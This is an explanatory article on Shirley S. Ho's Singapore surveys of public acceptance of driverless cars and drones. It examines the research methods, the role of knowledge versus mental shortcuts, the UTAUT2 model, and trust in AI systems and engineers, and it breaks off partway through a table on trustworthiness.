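# Shirley S. Ho's research on public acceptance of autonomous vehicles and drones

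## The studies and what they mean by acceptance

Shirley S. Ho is President's Chair Professor in Communication Studies at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore and studies how the public forms opinions about new technologies. Ho's earlier work compared attitudes to nanotechnology in Singapore and the United States. Ho also led Project PONdER, which, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Shirley Ho*, examined how people in Southeast Asia form their views on nuclear energy.

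Since 2018, Ho's team has asked people in Singapore about three kinds of vehicle that are controlled by software instead of a driver or pilot. These are the autonomous vehicle (AV), called a "driverless car" in Ho's earlier papers; the passenger drone, or air taxi, which carries people over short distances; and the delivery drone, which carries goods. By 2021 Singapore had opened every public road in the west of the island to AV tests, and drone food delivery has also been tested in the country. Ho's studies all examine whether residents would accept these vehicles, but "acceptance" does not mean the same thing in each study.

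### The research programme

The programme began with cars. In 2018, about 1,000 citizens and permanent residents took an online survey, rating statements about AVs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" (Ho, *What shapes our views of self-driving vehicles*, 2022). Ho, Leow and Leung published the results in 2020 in *Driving without the brain*, which examined what was associated with a person's willingness to use a driverless car. Average willingness was only slightly positive.

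The next study was an experiment on framing, the angle from which a message presents its subject. Participants read favourable and unfavourable blog posts about AVs. The posts dealt with safety, jobs and the economy, or the data such cars collect, three angles the team had found in the coverage of *The Straits Times*, a Singapore newspaper. According to Tech Xplore's *Safety concerns determine level of public support for driverless vehicles, finds study* (2021), participants afterwards judged driverless cars on pairs of words such as bad/good, foolish/wise and dangerous/safe, to measure their attitude, and then rated their support on a five-point scale.

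In February and March 2022, Ho and a graduate student, Tan Wenqi, held nine focus groups on autonomous public transport with 60 people, who were parents of young children, older adults, or people with disabilities that affect walking. One paper from this work, which Ho announced in *New pub on autonomous vehicles in Travel Behav & Soc (with Tan)*, compares 20 people with such disabilities and 21 older adults. Tan and Ho found that the two groups saw different barriers to using driverless transport, although public discussion in Singapore tends to pair them as natural beneficiaries. Averaging the results of a general survey would probably have hidden this difference.

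By the end of that year Ho was leading a new project, Achieving public Trust in AI in autoNomous vehicles in SinGapore, with money from AI Singapore, a national research programme. The project studies public trust in the governance of AI, and its team includes engineers, a legal scholar and a historian of technology. According to AI Singapore's ATTAIN*SG page, the expected benefit is that authorities can change policy "to achieve higher acceptance", which is a different task from finding out whether a technology deserves acceptance.

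Ho explains in *New pub on Perceptions of AI-powered drones in PUS (with Cheung)* that the drone studies are part of Project Descartes, which studies the social implications of hybrid AI (systems that combine machine learning with explicit models or rules). Ho and Justin Cheung, a doctoral student, ran one large survey in 2023 and have since published several papers from it.

| When | Method | People | Technology | Outcome measured |
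|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (published 2020) | Online survey | 1,006 | AVs (cars) | Willingness to use |
| Published 2021 | Online experiment with blog posts | Reportedly the same 1,006 | AVs (cars) | Attitude and support |
| February–March 2022 | Nine focus groups | 60 | AVs (public transport) | No score; concerns and communication needs |
| April–May 2023 (published 2024–2025) | Online survey | 1,002 | Passenger drones | Use intention, attitude, support |
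| April–May 2023 (published 2026) | Another part of the same survey | The same 1,002 | Delivery drones | Support |

### Willing, intending, supporting

The car survey measured willingness to use, meaning readiness to ride. Agreeing with a statement such as "I would be willing to ride in a driverless car" (an illustration, not the survey's wording) commits a respondent to very little.

Use intention is a firmer measure because it means a stated plan to use the technology once it is available. It also comes in degrees. In the 2023 survey, 45.7% of respondents said they intended to take passenger drones when the service arrives, and 36.2% planned to do so regularly, according to NTU Singapore's *Close to 5 in 10 say they will take air taxis*. Roughly a fifth of those who intended to take the drones apparently planned to do so only occasionally.

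In *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence*, Cheung and Ho (2026) measured support with three statements, on development, deployment and government funding of research. The statement on deployment was "I support the deployment of autonomous delivery drones in Singapore." Support, unlike some other measures of acceptance, does not cover the respondent's own behaviour.

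A person's support for a technology can easily differ from their intention to use it. A retired woman who buys everything at the market downstairs may be glad for drones to fly medicine to outlying islands and agree with all three of Cheung and Ho's statements, yet never order a drone delivery herself. A business traveller might plan to take an air taxi to the airport but object to spending public money on developing the service. A high support score is therefore a poor forecast of demand, and low intention to use doesn't necessarily mean opposition.

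There is a hint of the gap in the numbers, though it takes a second survey to see it. In 2019 another NTU group put questions about drones to 1,050 citizens and permanent residents. As Tan, Lim and colleagues report in *Public Acceptance of Drone Applications in a Highly Urbanized Environment*, 62.0% supported commercial and industrial operators using drones to transport people, some 16 percentage points more than the share of Ho's respondents who intended to ride in one four years later. The samples, questions and answer scales all differ, so this is suggestive at most. (Tan and colleagues also defined a drone as any aircraft without a pilot on board, which includes the remotely piloted kind. Ho's team asked only about fully autonomous ones.)

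The 2019 survey matters more for showing that acceptance depends on place. Tan and colleagues showed respondents pictures of a drone over four kinds of area, told them to imagine the scene, and had them rate statements such as "I can accept the use of drones in recreational parks" on a scale from 1 to 6. Average acceptance was 3.87 over housing, 4.30 in business districts, 4.40 in recreational areas and 4.58 in industrial zones. The scale's midpoint is 3.5, so respondents on average only slightly accepted drones over housing.

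The reasons for acceptance also seemed to differ by place. Fears and concerns were most strongly linked to acceptance of drones over housing and had no detectable link to it in industrial zones. Perceived benefits were linked to acceptance everywhere, but least strongly over housing. Support also varied by purpose, from 92.1% for government search and rescue to 62.0% for carrying passengers.

This matters for delivery drones because most parcels go to homes. Cheung and Ho's statements refer to drones "in Singapore" without specifying where. A respondent could agree with all of them while picturing a port or an industrial estate, and still object to a drone flying past their twentieth-floor bedroom window.

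### How to read the numbers

Most of Ho's results are based on a five-point agreement scale, where 1 is "strongly disagree", 3 is neutral and 5 is "strongly agree". The researchers average each person's answers to several statements on one theme, then average across people. Mean support for delivery drones was 3.65, between neutral and "agree". You cannot tell from the mean how many people agreed, because widespread mild support can produce the same figure as a mix of strong support and opposition. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around the mean, was 0.79.

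To find out what goes with support, the team used regression, which fits an equation of this form:

support = constant + b₁ × (trust) + b₂ × (news attention) + … + error

Each b is the difference in support associated with a one-point difference in that predictor among people who are alike on all the others. Because the predictors have different spreads, researchers usually convert the b's into standardised coefficients, written β. A β of .11 means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor are .11 of a standard deviation higher on the outcome, if the other predictors are equal.

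In hierarchical regression, researchers enter predictors in stages, or blocks, and measure how much more variation each block explains. One of Cheung and Ho's predictors was the propensity to trust AI, a general inclination to rely on AI systems of any kind. They first entered seven background variables, including age, gender, education and type of housing, which accounted for 3.8% of the variation in support. Trust, entered second, explained another 19.3 percentage points and had a β of .45. They then added news attention, knowledge, the credibility of information sources, and perceived risks and benefits. By the last stage, the β for trust had fallen to .11, so a person who scored about three quarters of a point higher on trust than another scored only about 0.09 of a point higher on support.

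How important trust appears depends a good deal on the order in which predictors enter the model. Trusting people also tend to believe scientists and to see benefits in drones, and whichever predictor enters first is counted as explaining the variation they share. Cheung and Ho based their order on an assumed causal sequence, which is common practice. They also ran a relative weight analysis, which divides the shared variation among the predictors regardless of order. In that analysis, trust accounts for 5.45 percentage points of the variation in support, compared with 19.3 when the predictors are entered in order. When the two figures differ this much, the relative weight is the safer guide to a predictor's importance.

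In mediation, one variable is linked to another through a third. In an invented example, people one standard deviation higher on news attention are 0.4 higher on trust, and people one standard deviation higher on trust are 0.5 higher on support, with attention held constant. The indirect link from attention to support is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Any remaining link between attention and support is direct. Researchers call the mediation full when they detect no direct link and partial when some of it remains.

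The arrows in a mediation diagram show a sequence that the researchers assumed rather than observed. Everyone in the 2023 survey answered all the questions in one sitting. If people who follow drone news are more supportive, the news may have won them over, or they may already have liked drones and looked for news about them. A third factor, such as a fondness for gadgets, may also explain both. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, however many variables the analysis includes, so Cheung and Ho "refrain from causality claims".

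Summaries for the public are less careful about causation. NTU Singapore's *Trust in engineers' skills drives use of unmanned 'flying cars'* (2026) describes people as more receptive to passenger drones "when" someone explains the algorithms to them. The evidence is a survey, which can show only that explanation and receptiveness are correlated. The framing experiment provides stronger evidence of causation because the researchers controlled what participants read before measuring their opinions.

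### How many samples there really are

Much of this research relies on the 2023 survey, for which a research company collected answers online, in English, between 28 April and 17 May. Respondents were citizens or permanent residents aged 21 or over, and the company used quotas to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Before the questions on delivery drones, each person had to spend at least 30 seconds on a page with a definition and a picture. The team dropped anyone who failed more than one of three attention checks or did not finish in a reasonable time. That left 1,002 people, of whom 74.4% were Chinese, 14.0% Malay and 8.5% Indian, and about a fifth were 65 or older.

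Quotas make a sample resemble the population only on the chosen traits. Education was not one of them, and about 54% of respondents held a university degree. The sample also excluded people who do not read English or do not take online surveys. Cheung and Ho acknowledge this problem for older adults who are uneasy with technology, and these people might well be among the warier members of the public.

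At least four papers draw on these 1,002 people. The first, which Ho introduced in *New article in Technology in Society (with Cheung)*, concerns the intention to use passenger drones. Two more followed in 2025. One covers news and public support for passenger drones, and the other, in *Scientific Reports*, covers trust in the engineers who build them. Cheung and Ho cite all three as coming from a separate portion of the survey they used for delivery drones, which confirms that the *Scientific Reports* paper has the same respondents.

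The two car papers also overlap, according to Tech Xplore: the 2020 and 2021 studies used "the same sample of 1,006 Singaporeans". But in the same account, the team chose its frames from newspaper coverage between 2015 and 2020, and an experiment designed in 2018 could not have used coverage from 2020. Perhaps the same people came back for a second session, or perhaps one of the dates is inexact.

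Half a dozen quantitative papers draw on about two groups of people. The passenger-drone papers agree that news attention matters, but they use the same sample, so their agreement is not independent replication. If that sample happened to contain unusually trusting people, the results of all those papers would reflect it. Agreement between the car survey and the delivery-drone study is stronger evidence, because Cheung and Ho recruited a separate sample five years later to test whether the earlier finding about knowledge would hold for a new technology.

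## Does knowing more make people more accepting?

Scientists who meet resistance to a new technology often assume that people oppose it because they know too little about it, so teaching them should raise support. This assumption is called the knowledge deficit model. The name comes from the model's critics, and according to *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (2010), science communication scholars use it mainly when arguing against the idea.

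According to the cognitive miser model, people judge by mental shortcuts, or heuristics, because thinking takes effort. Hardly anyone will study flight software before forming an opinion on drones. People rely instead on things like whether they trust those in charge and what impression the news has left.

Ho's team tests the two models by putting knowledge and shortcuts into the same regression. A positive coefficient for knowledge would support the deficit model, while a weak one would support the cognitive miser model if shortcuts still predicted acceptance. Earlier research on science in general gives the deficit model modest support. A 2008 meta-analysis by Allum and colleagues, summarised in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (2024), found a small positive correlation between science knowledge and favourable attitudes, but its size and even its direction varied with the topic.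 On contentious issues the link often weakens or reverses, according to *Beyond deficit and coexistence* (2026).

### Driverless cars

In the 2018 car survey, Ho and colleagues found no significant link between willingness to use a driverless car and knowledge of either science in general or AVs. Affect, a person's good or bad feeling about something, was especially strongly linked to willingness. Perceived benefits accounted for part of that link. People with warmer feelings saw more benefits, and people who saw more benefits were more willing. Ho reports that deference to scientists and attention to the media also mattered.

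On average, respondents rated the risks of AVs above the benefits but were still slightly willing to use them. According to Tech Xplore, they accepted that AVs could save fuel and make elderly and disabled people more independent, but worried about technical errors, hackers and location tracking. The average scores for risk and benefit come from different lists of statements, so the higher risk score doesn't prove that people thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

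These results fit the cognitive miser model, but affect is very close to the outcome it is used to predict. Someone who says that driverless cars give them a good feeling has nearly said that they would ride in one, so almost any test of factual knowledge would look like a weak predictor by comparison.

### Delivery drones

To measure what people knew about delivery drones, Cheung and Ho worked with drone engineers to write ten statements for respondents to mark true, false or not sure. Some true statements were that delivery drones carry pizzas and do most of their information processing on board. Some false ones were that the drones date from the early 2000s and that using them for deliveries was legal in Singapore. Respondents scored an average of 3.66 out of 10.

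On its own, knowledge had a correlation of .25 with support, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its coefficient shrank as Cheung and Ho added other predictors. Knowledge had a β of .10 in a model that included background variables, the propensity to trust AI and news attention. This fell to .04 when they added the credibility of information sources, and to .02 when they also added perceived risks and benefits. The final coefficient was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

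| Predictor | Correlation with support | β in the final model | Relative weight (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits | .59 | .29 | 12.42 |
| Credibility of authorities | .60 | .24 | 11.79 |
| Credibility of scientists | .59 | .21 | 10.75 |
| Propensity to trust AI | .46 | .11 | 5.45 |
| News attention | .43 | .11 | 4.88 |
| Credibility of business leaders | .42 | −.05 (not significant) | 3.51 |
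| Knowledge | .25 | .02 (not significant) | 1.25 |
| Perceived risks | .06 (not significant) | −.09 | 0.51 |

The full model explains 52.2% of the variation in support. Cheung and Ho label the relative weights as percentages of the explained variation, but the weights, including the small ones for background variables, add up to 52.2, so they must be percentage points of the total variation. Knowledge has more than twice the weight of perceived risks, even though the coefficient for perceived risks is significant and the one for knowledge is not. Most of the variation that knowledge could explain overlaps with what other predictors explain.

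Source credibility added 16.8 percentage points when it entered the model, and perceived risks and benefits then added 4.5. In the paper's discussion, Cheung and Ho attribute the 16.8 points to risks and benefits, but the results table lists them under credibility. "Authorities" means the Singapore government and international bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Cheung and Ho connect the authorities' importance to Singaporeans' high trust in government, and they don't expect the same result in countries where people distrust their institutions.

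Cheung and Ho write that the public "discounted" information from business leaders, but respondents rated business leaders' credibility above neutral, at an average of 3.24, compared with 3.56 for scientists and 3.69 for authorities. People who trust business leaders also tend to trust scientists, and once the model accounts for that overlap, trust in business leaders adds nothing detectable. The "scientists" measure also partly reflects trust in industry, because half of it covers engineers and programmers who work for drone companies.

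Cheung and Ho suggest that if information has to come from a company, naming the source later may limit the damage from the company's low credibility. This is in some tension with their warning that people can lose confidence in a source when they see its persuasion as manipulative.

### Perceived risks

Perceived risk has almost no correlation with support, yet its coefficient is negative. The explanation is that people who saw more risks in delivery drones also tended to see more benefits (a correlation of .27). Three correlations are enough to show what happens. In a model with only risks and benefits as predictors, the coefficient for risk is:

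β(risk) = (.06 − .59 × .27) / (1 − .27²) ≈ −.11

Support has a correlation of .06 with perceived risk and .59 with perceived benefits. If two people both expect drones to shorten delivery times and ease traffic, the one who sees more danger from hackers will probably be a little less supportive. But across the whole sample, people who see many dangers often see many advantages too, and the two tendencies nearly cancel out.

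Cheung and Ho had expected perceived risks and benefits to have opposite effects on support, as they do in much of the literature. They suggest that people may hold mixed views, or may not yet think about the risks because few have encountered a delivery drone. The wording of the survey may also have contributed. Nearly every statement on both lists says that drones "may" do something, which is hard to deny, and people can agree that a drone may be confused by an unexpected situation without worrying about it. Some people also tend to agree with any survey statement, which would raise their scores for risks, benefits and support together.

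### The indirect path

Knowledge no longer predicted support once credibility and perceived benefits were added to the analysis, so Cheung and Ho tested whether it was linked to support indirectly, through those factors. In their mediation model, each extra correct answer was associated with .033 of a point more support through perceived benefits, about .02 through the credibility of scientists, and about .02 through the credibility of authorities. They detected no direct link between knowledge and support.

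The path through perceived risk was slightly negative, at −.004. In the drone survey, people who knew more saw very slightly more risk (a correlation of .08), whereas *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* (2025) puts forward the common argument that knowledge lowers perceived risk by resolving uncertainty. The survey result is not so strange given what the test covered. Someone who got full marks would know that drones can deliver vaccines, but also that they often carry cameras and that Singapore law did not make clear who was responsible for an accident. Some of these facts are reassuring and some are not, so there was little reason to expect people with higher total scores to be much more supportive.

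The mediation model probably overstates the indirect link. It holds age, education and other background variables constant, but not news attention or the propensity to trust AI. People who follow drone news know more about drones and also trust the sources more, so some of the link attributed to knowledge can come from following the news. Two more correct answers, about one standard deviation, are associated with roughly .14 of a point more support through the indirect paths, but only about .08 of a point more in the regression stage that holds trust and news attention constant.

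### How strong is the case against knowledge?

Cheung and Ho conclude that the cognitive miser model "prevailed", but their measure of knowledge is the weakest part of their case. Most respondents got between one and six answers right. Cheung and Ho acknowledge that some of the technical statements may have been too hard for laypeople, and that there is a possible floor effect, in which scores bunch near the bottom of the scale and make a real relationship harder to detect. Respondents averaged 3.66 correct answers, whereas random guessing would average 5. They scored lower because they were told not to guess and "not sure" counted as wrong, so the test partly measures how willing people are to commit to an answer. The sample also included so few well-informed people that the survey provides little evidence about how thorough knowledge would affect acceptance.

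The final coefficient can also understate how much knowledge matters. Suppose a woman learns that drones can carry vaccines, sees more benefit in them as a result, and comes to support them, as the deficit model predicts. The final regression compares people who see the same benefits and trust the same sources, so it leaves out this effect of her knowledge. A coefficient near zero therefore shows only that knowledge has no detectable link to support apart from any link through perceived benefits and trust.

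The β of .10, from before credibility and perceived benefits were added to the model, is a fairer estimate of the overall link between knowledge and acceptance. It is small but statistically significant. It would be too low if learning about drones also makes people trust AI more, and too high if supporters read more about drones because they already support them.

Calling perceived benefits a "heuristic" also biases the comparison in favor of mental shortcuts. The survey asked whether drones may use less energy or cause fewer traffic jams. A person could form those beliefs from a vague impression or from careful reading, and would give the same answers either way. If some of the answers came from reasoning, then perceived benefits, the strongest predictor in the model, are not clearly evidence for mental shortcuts. The evidence on source credibility is better, since relying on a trusted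 scientist or regulator lets people avoid working through the details themselves.

Cheung and Ho accept part of this. They reject the idea that knowledge has no value ("Not so") and suggest that both models may be partly right. They point out that their test covered one application, while AI literacy also includes practical skill and the ability to judge a system critically. Although shortcuts predict support better, they want authorities to teach people about the technology because acceptance without understanding may be ethically troubling. This ethical argument doesn't depend on whether knowledge increases support.

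### The Chinese surveys

The most direct challenge comes from Tan, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Knowledge as a key determinant of public support for autonomous vehicles*. (This Tan, of Hunan University, is not the Tan of the 2019 drone survey.) They studied 4,112 people in China across five separate samples and found that people who knew more were more supportive of AVs. General science knowledge had a β of .109 in one sample, and knowledge of AVs had a β of .095 in another.

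These figures contradict each other less than they seem to. In each case the share of variation explained is the square of β, as in a regression with a single predictor. The coefficients are therefore plain correlations, with nothing else held constant, and the comparable figure from the drone survey is .25. On that comparison, knowledge was more strongly linked to support in Singapore than in China. In the Chinese samples, factual knowledge explained only about 1% of the variation in support, and the two teams disagree mostly about how to interpret such a weak relationship.

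Self-assessed knowledge mattered more than scores on the science and AV tests. Its coefficients were between .21 and .31, at least twice those for the test scores. People can feel well informed without being so, and that feeling might itself work as a mental shortcut.

In one sample, Tan and colleagues asked 995 people to picture three situations. Factual knowledge went with support for AVs on the open road, but it had no significant link to support when people imagined riding in an AV themselves or having family or friends ride in one. This may help to explain why Ho's car survey, which asked about personal use, found nothing. (Another Chinese sample did find a weak link with a measure that combined support with willingness to ride in and buy an AV, so the pattern isn't consistent.)

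The same sample raises a difficulty for the deficit model. When people imagined riding in an AV, supporters averaged 5.04 correct answers out of 10, opponents 4.87 and neutral respondents 4.45. Supporters and opponents did not differ significantly. Neutral respondents, who knew least, may have had no firm opinion because the subject did not interest them. In an earlier US study, by contrast, Sanbonmatsu, Strayer and colleagues (2018) found that the consumers who knew least had the most negative views of fully automated vehicles.

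A reading study by the Hunan team comes closest to testing whether teaching people changes their minds. The team gave 808 people three short texts on the history, definition and regulation of AVs, and measured their support before and after. Support rose among 45.5% of them and fell among 34.7%, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that information makes people more supportive. Those who answered more questions correctly afterwards tended to gain more support, but the link was weak (β = .103), and people who read closely may already have been more open to AVs. The team reports no comparison group that read something else.

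Cheung and Ho offer a different explanation for mixed results, drawn from Ho's surveys on other technologies. Factual knowledge predicted support for nuclear energy, but not for new kinds of fish feed or AVs. They speculate that people rely on mental shortcuts when a technology is new, opaque and feels close to them, and reason more when a threat seems distant. The idea is testable, but so far it is an after-the-fact explanation of a few surveys that measured knowledge in different ways.

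### What the public and developers see

The deficit model attributes disagreement between experts and the public to gaps in the public's knowledge. In *Explicating multiple dimensions of public’s and technology developers’ mental models*, Ho and Goh (2025) held seven focus groups in Singapore with drivers, non-drivers and technology developers. They mapped the participants' mental models, meaning their understanding of how a thing works and what it will lead to. All the groups saw benefits in future AV transport services, but they differed over risks, most notably risks in the technology itself and risks to society.

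A related set of discussions with 56 members of the public and nine experts gives examples of such differences. In *Trustworthiness of AI for autonomous vehicles*, Ho and Goh report that members of the public wanted a vehicle that could call for medical help in an emergency. Drivers also wanted it to produce a report after an accident to help settle who was liable. One developer was more concerned with driving style, because software can easily brake hard or change lanes abruptly, but passengers may trust it less if it does.

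These focus groups were too small to show how common each view is, but they show that people can disagree about AVs without either side having its facts wrong. For example, a driver who asks who will pay after a crash has thought about the technology, and learning how its sensors work would not answer that question.

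## The UTAUT2 model and trust in AI systems and engineers

Trust mattered more than knowledge for delivery drones. To study passenger drones, Ho's team added trust to the extended Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT2), a general theory of why people take up a technology. The original UTAUT combined eight older theories in 2003 and mostly concerned employees deciding whether to use new systems at work. *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Thong and Xu, 2012) adapted it to consumers, who choose a technology freely and pay for it themselves.

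### The seven predictors

UTAUT2 predicts people's intention to use a technology from seven perceptions of it. The first four in the table come from UTAUT, and Venkatesh and colleagues added the other three. The examples are illustrative and don't come from Ho's survey.

| Predictor | Meaning | Passenger-drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | How much the technology would help a person do something | "An air taxi would get me to the airport sooner than a car." |
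| Effort expectancy | How easy it would be to use | "I could book a flight and board without help." |
| Social influence | Whether people who matter to a person think they should use it | "My children think I should take air taxis." |
| Facilitating conditions | Whether a person has the resources and support to use it | "There is a landing pad near my flat." |
| Hedonic motivation | How much fun it would be | "I would enjoy the view." |
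| Price value | Whether the benefits are worth the money | "The time I save is worth the fare." |
| Habit | How far a person uses it automatically, having learned to | "I take an air taxi to work without thinking about it." |

Venkatesh and colleagues tested the model on 1,512 users of mobile internet and collected data on their use four months after the first survey. UTAUT2 explained 74% of the variation in intention, compared with 56% for the older model, and 52% of the variation in use, compared with 40%. In the model, how much a perception matters also depends on age, gender and experience, so price might matter more to one group than to another.

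### What Ho and Cheung found

Ho and Cheung (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence, trust in engineers, and news media*, added four predictors to the seven: news media attention, trust in the AI system, trust in AI engineers, and attitude. Their data come from the 2023 survey, in which 45.7% of respondents intended to take air taxis.

Attention to news, trust in the AI system, attitude and several of the seven original UTAUT2 factors directly predicted intention to use. Habit, one of those seven, was the strongest predictor. Trust in engineers had no detectable direct link to intention.

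UTAUT2 does not include attitude, and Ho and Cheung argue that it should when the public has little information about a technology and little chance to use it. This seems right, because in 2023 nobody in Singapore knew what an air taxi ride would cost, so respondents could not base their answers about price value on a price. They probably answered from a general feeling about air taxis, which questions about attitude measure more directly.

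Habit is a stranger predictor because respondents had no air taxi service to get used to. Venkatesh and colleagues describe experience as necessary but not sufficient for habit, and researchers usually count experience from a person's first use of the technology. Responses to the habit statements probably reflected an expectation that flying would become routine. Like affect in the car survey, this expectation is so close to the outcome that a strong link is almost guaranteed. The link does little to explain why people want to fly, and it makes other predictors look weaker.

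Using intention as a stand-in for behaviour raises a similar worry. Even for mobile internet, a service people could already use, UTAUT2 explained much less of the variation in use than in intention. However, a meta-analysis of 60 UTAUT2 studies, also titled *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology*, found that the link from intention to use was the strongest in the model. But researchers can measure use only for technology that is already available. A person who plans to buy a phone knows roughly what phones cost and whether they work, while Ho's respondents were predicting their reaction to a service with no fare, timetable or safety record. The 45.7% is therefore better read as a sign of early goodwill than as a forecast of how many people will use the service.

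### Other surveys based on UTAUT

Another survey in Singapore had different results. Pande and Taeihagh (2021), in *Investigating User Acceptance of Autonomous Systems*, asked 500 people online about autonomous systems as a class, using pictures that included a driverless car, a companion robot and an unmanned aircraft. They added fear and trust in government to the older UTAUT model. Social influence and trust in government predicted intention to use the systems. The effects of performance expectancy, effort expectancy and fear were in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

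It would be surprising if usefulness made no difference, and the wording of the questionnaire may explain part of the result. Pande and Taeihagh's measure of effort expectancy includes statements about saving time and raising productivity, which concern usefulness. When two predictors measure much the same thing, they split the link with the outcome, and neither may reach significance. The study's measure of social influence, by contrast, can exaggerate the effect of other people's opinions. One of its two statements, "I would like people who are important to me to use autonomous systems", describes the respondent's own enthusiasm rather than pressure from others, so it would predict intention even if there were no such pressure.

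The result for trust in government is easier to believe, since the authorities' credibility also mattered in the delivery-drone study. It also shows a gap in Ho and Cheung's model of passenger drones, which includes trust in the software and its builders but not in the regulator that would certify the aircraft.

Outside Ho's group, *Societal acceptance of urban air mobility based on the technology adoption framework* combined UTAUT with initial trust, which is the trust people have in something before they experience it. Social influence and initial trust were the most significant predictors of intention to use urban air transport. This supports Ho and Cheung's decision to add trust to the model, although it doesn't show whether people trust the aircraft or its makers.

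### Are these two kinds of trust?

Researchers have usually treated trust in AI as trust in the system itself. Ho and Cheung's main claim is that people also place trust in the engineers, and that this second kind of trust works differently. Their evidence is a mediation analysis with attitude in the middle:

1. People who trust the AI system more have a more favourable attitude to passenger drones, and people with a more favourable attitude are more likely to intend to use them.
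2. Trust in the system still predicts intention among people with the same attitude, so the mediation is partial.
3. People who trust the engineers more also have a more favourable attitude, and through it a stronger intention.
4. Among people with the same attitude, trust in the engineers no longer predicts intention, so the mediation is full.

Among people who like the idea of air taxis equally well, those with more confidence in the flight software are more likely to plan on flying. When people differ only in their confidence in the engineers, the analysis found no link between that confidence and their plans. This may be because a passenger's life depends on the software during the flight, whereas the engineers' skill is a less direct reason to think well of the project as a whole.

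The distinction makes sense conceptually. A person could think the engineers are excellent but suspect that their employer rushed the software out, or trust an aircraft with ten years of safe flights while knowing nothing about who built it. It is harder to say whether respondents made the distinction in 2023.

Ho and Cheung found that news attention was linked about equally strongly to both kinds of trust, and they conclude from this that the two can be seen separately. This is weak support, because the links would also be similar if the two sets of statements measured exactly the same thing.

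The contrast between partial and full mediation is better evidence, but it can also mislead, because one direct link can be statistically significant and the other not without good evidence that the two differ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct link to intention were .12 for trust in the system and .06 for trust in engineers, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of .04. Researchers would report a direct link for trust in the system, because its estimate is three standard errors from zero, but not for trust in engineers, whose estimate is only one and a half standard errors from zero. Yet if the errors are independent, the difference between the two links has a standard error of √(.04² + .04²) ≈ .057, about as large as the difference itself.

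A more direct check is how strongly the two kinds of trust correlate. The same respondents' answers about delivery drones give a rough substitute. Cheung and Ho report a correlation of .46 between the propensity to trust AI and trust in information from scientists, a group that includes engineers and programmers at drone companies. Imprecise measurement lowers correlations, and a standard correction divides by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities, here .90 and .77:

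.46 / √(.90 × .77) ≈ .55

If trust in AI and trust in its makers were the same, the corrected figure would be close to 1. People therefore seem to separate the two, at least when the questions are this different. Trust in a particular drone's software is probably closer to trust in the engineers who wrote it than a general inclination to trust AI is, so the true figure for passenger drones could well be higher.

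The same calculation for trust in scientists and trust in authorities gives about .93. Respondents barely distinguished between the two as sources of information, perhaps partly because they rated both with the same question. They seem to have distinguished machines from people more easily than one group of experts from another.

To test whether trust in AI systems is distinct from trust in their engineers, researchers could fit two models to the answers about passenger drones, one with a single trust factor and one with two, and see whether the second fits clearly better. They could also run an experiment in which they describe the same aircraft as having a strong or weak flight record and experienced or inexperienced engineers.

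People mention trust in AI systems and trust in engineers separately when they talk freely. In *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load*, the most common worry among 41 participants was whether an AV could drive safely and reliably, and participants also raised distrust of the companies that build AVs. Ho and Goh found that members of the public wanted the AI in an AV to be functional, reliable, helpful, controllable and explainable. Controllability is a reasonable criterion for trusting software but not for trusting an engineer.

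Trust in the AI system and trust in its engineers may also diverge over time. Before a service starts, people have little except the makers' reputation to judge the software by, but once aircraft are flying, passengers can judge the system by its record.

### Explainability

Two later papers from the same survey are about explainable AI, meaning AI whose decisions and underlying model lay users can understand. Both study perceived explainability, which is a person's belief that an AI system's workings can be explained to them. People can hold this belief before they have any contact with the system.

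In *Explainable AI and Trust* (2025), Cheung and Ho divided trust in the AI system into trust in its performance (how well it operates), its purpose (whether its objectives match people's own goals), and its process (whether it makes decisions appropriately). According to *New pub on Perceptions of AI-powered drones in PUS (with Cheung)*, people who thought the AI was more explainable had more trust of all three kinds, but only trust in performance predicted support for passenger drones.

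The second paper, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, similarly divided trust in the engineers into trust in their technical ability, their care for users' welfare, and their ethics. NTU Singapore reports that perceived explainability was again associated with all three, but only trust in the engineers' technical ability predicted a favourable view of air taxis and willingness to use them.

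Trust in engineers' ethics adds nothing detectable once the model includes trust in their ability. This doesn't show that people don't care whether engineers are ethical, because people who think engineers are competent probably also tend to think them honest and caring. The two predictors may therefore overlap, as trust in business leaders and trust in scientists did in the delivery-drone study.

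Almost certainly nobody in these studies saw an explanation, despite the wording of NTU's summary. In the delivery-drone part of the survey, every respondent read the same brief introduction to AI, and nobody received a fuller explanation than anyone else. Cheung and Ho also leave experiments with different kinds of explanation to future research, such as comparing text with audio, or "how" with "why".

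The finding is about people who believe that the AI can be explained, and they can believe this without understanding anything about how the drone flies. The direction of the link is also uncertain, because a respondent who already trusts engineers may assume that they could explain their system if asked.

*From Black Box to Transparency*, a paper on visual explanations in autonomous driving, reviews research on how explanations affect trust and reports mixed results. In some studies, explanations made no significant difference. Short explanations tied to the task tended to help, while complicated or inconsistent ones could reduce trust. An airline might therefore reassure more passengers by telling them why the aircraft had just changed course than by publishing the full design of its flight software.

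### Trust and trustworthiness

All these surveys measure trust, which is a person's willingness to depend on someone or something. Trustworthiness refers instead to the qualities that make someone worth depending on. Goh and Ho (2024), in *Trustworthiness of Policymakers, Technology Developers, and Media Organizations Involved in Introducing AI*, explored which qualities people in Singapore would look for in those who bring AVs to the roads. They drew on the discussions with 56 members of the public mentioned earlier. These took place in six focus groups in July and August 2023, with drivers and non-drivers in separate groups.

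Goh and Ho started with an established model of trust in organisations, which has three dimensions: ability, benevolence (wanting to do good for others) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). They then looked for qualities that the model did not include.

| | Policymakers | Technology developers | Media organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Technical knowledge, skill in making policy | Knowledge, accreditation, vision, products that work | Knowledge of AI and AVs, skill in producing content |
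| Benevolence | Putting road users' safety before profit | Meeting users' needs, such as data security and low cost | Meeting the public's need for information, including that of elderly and disabled people |
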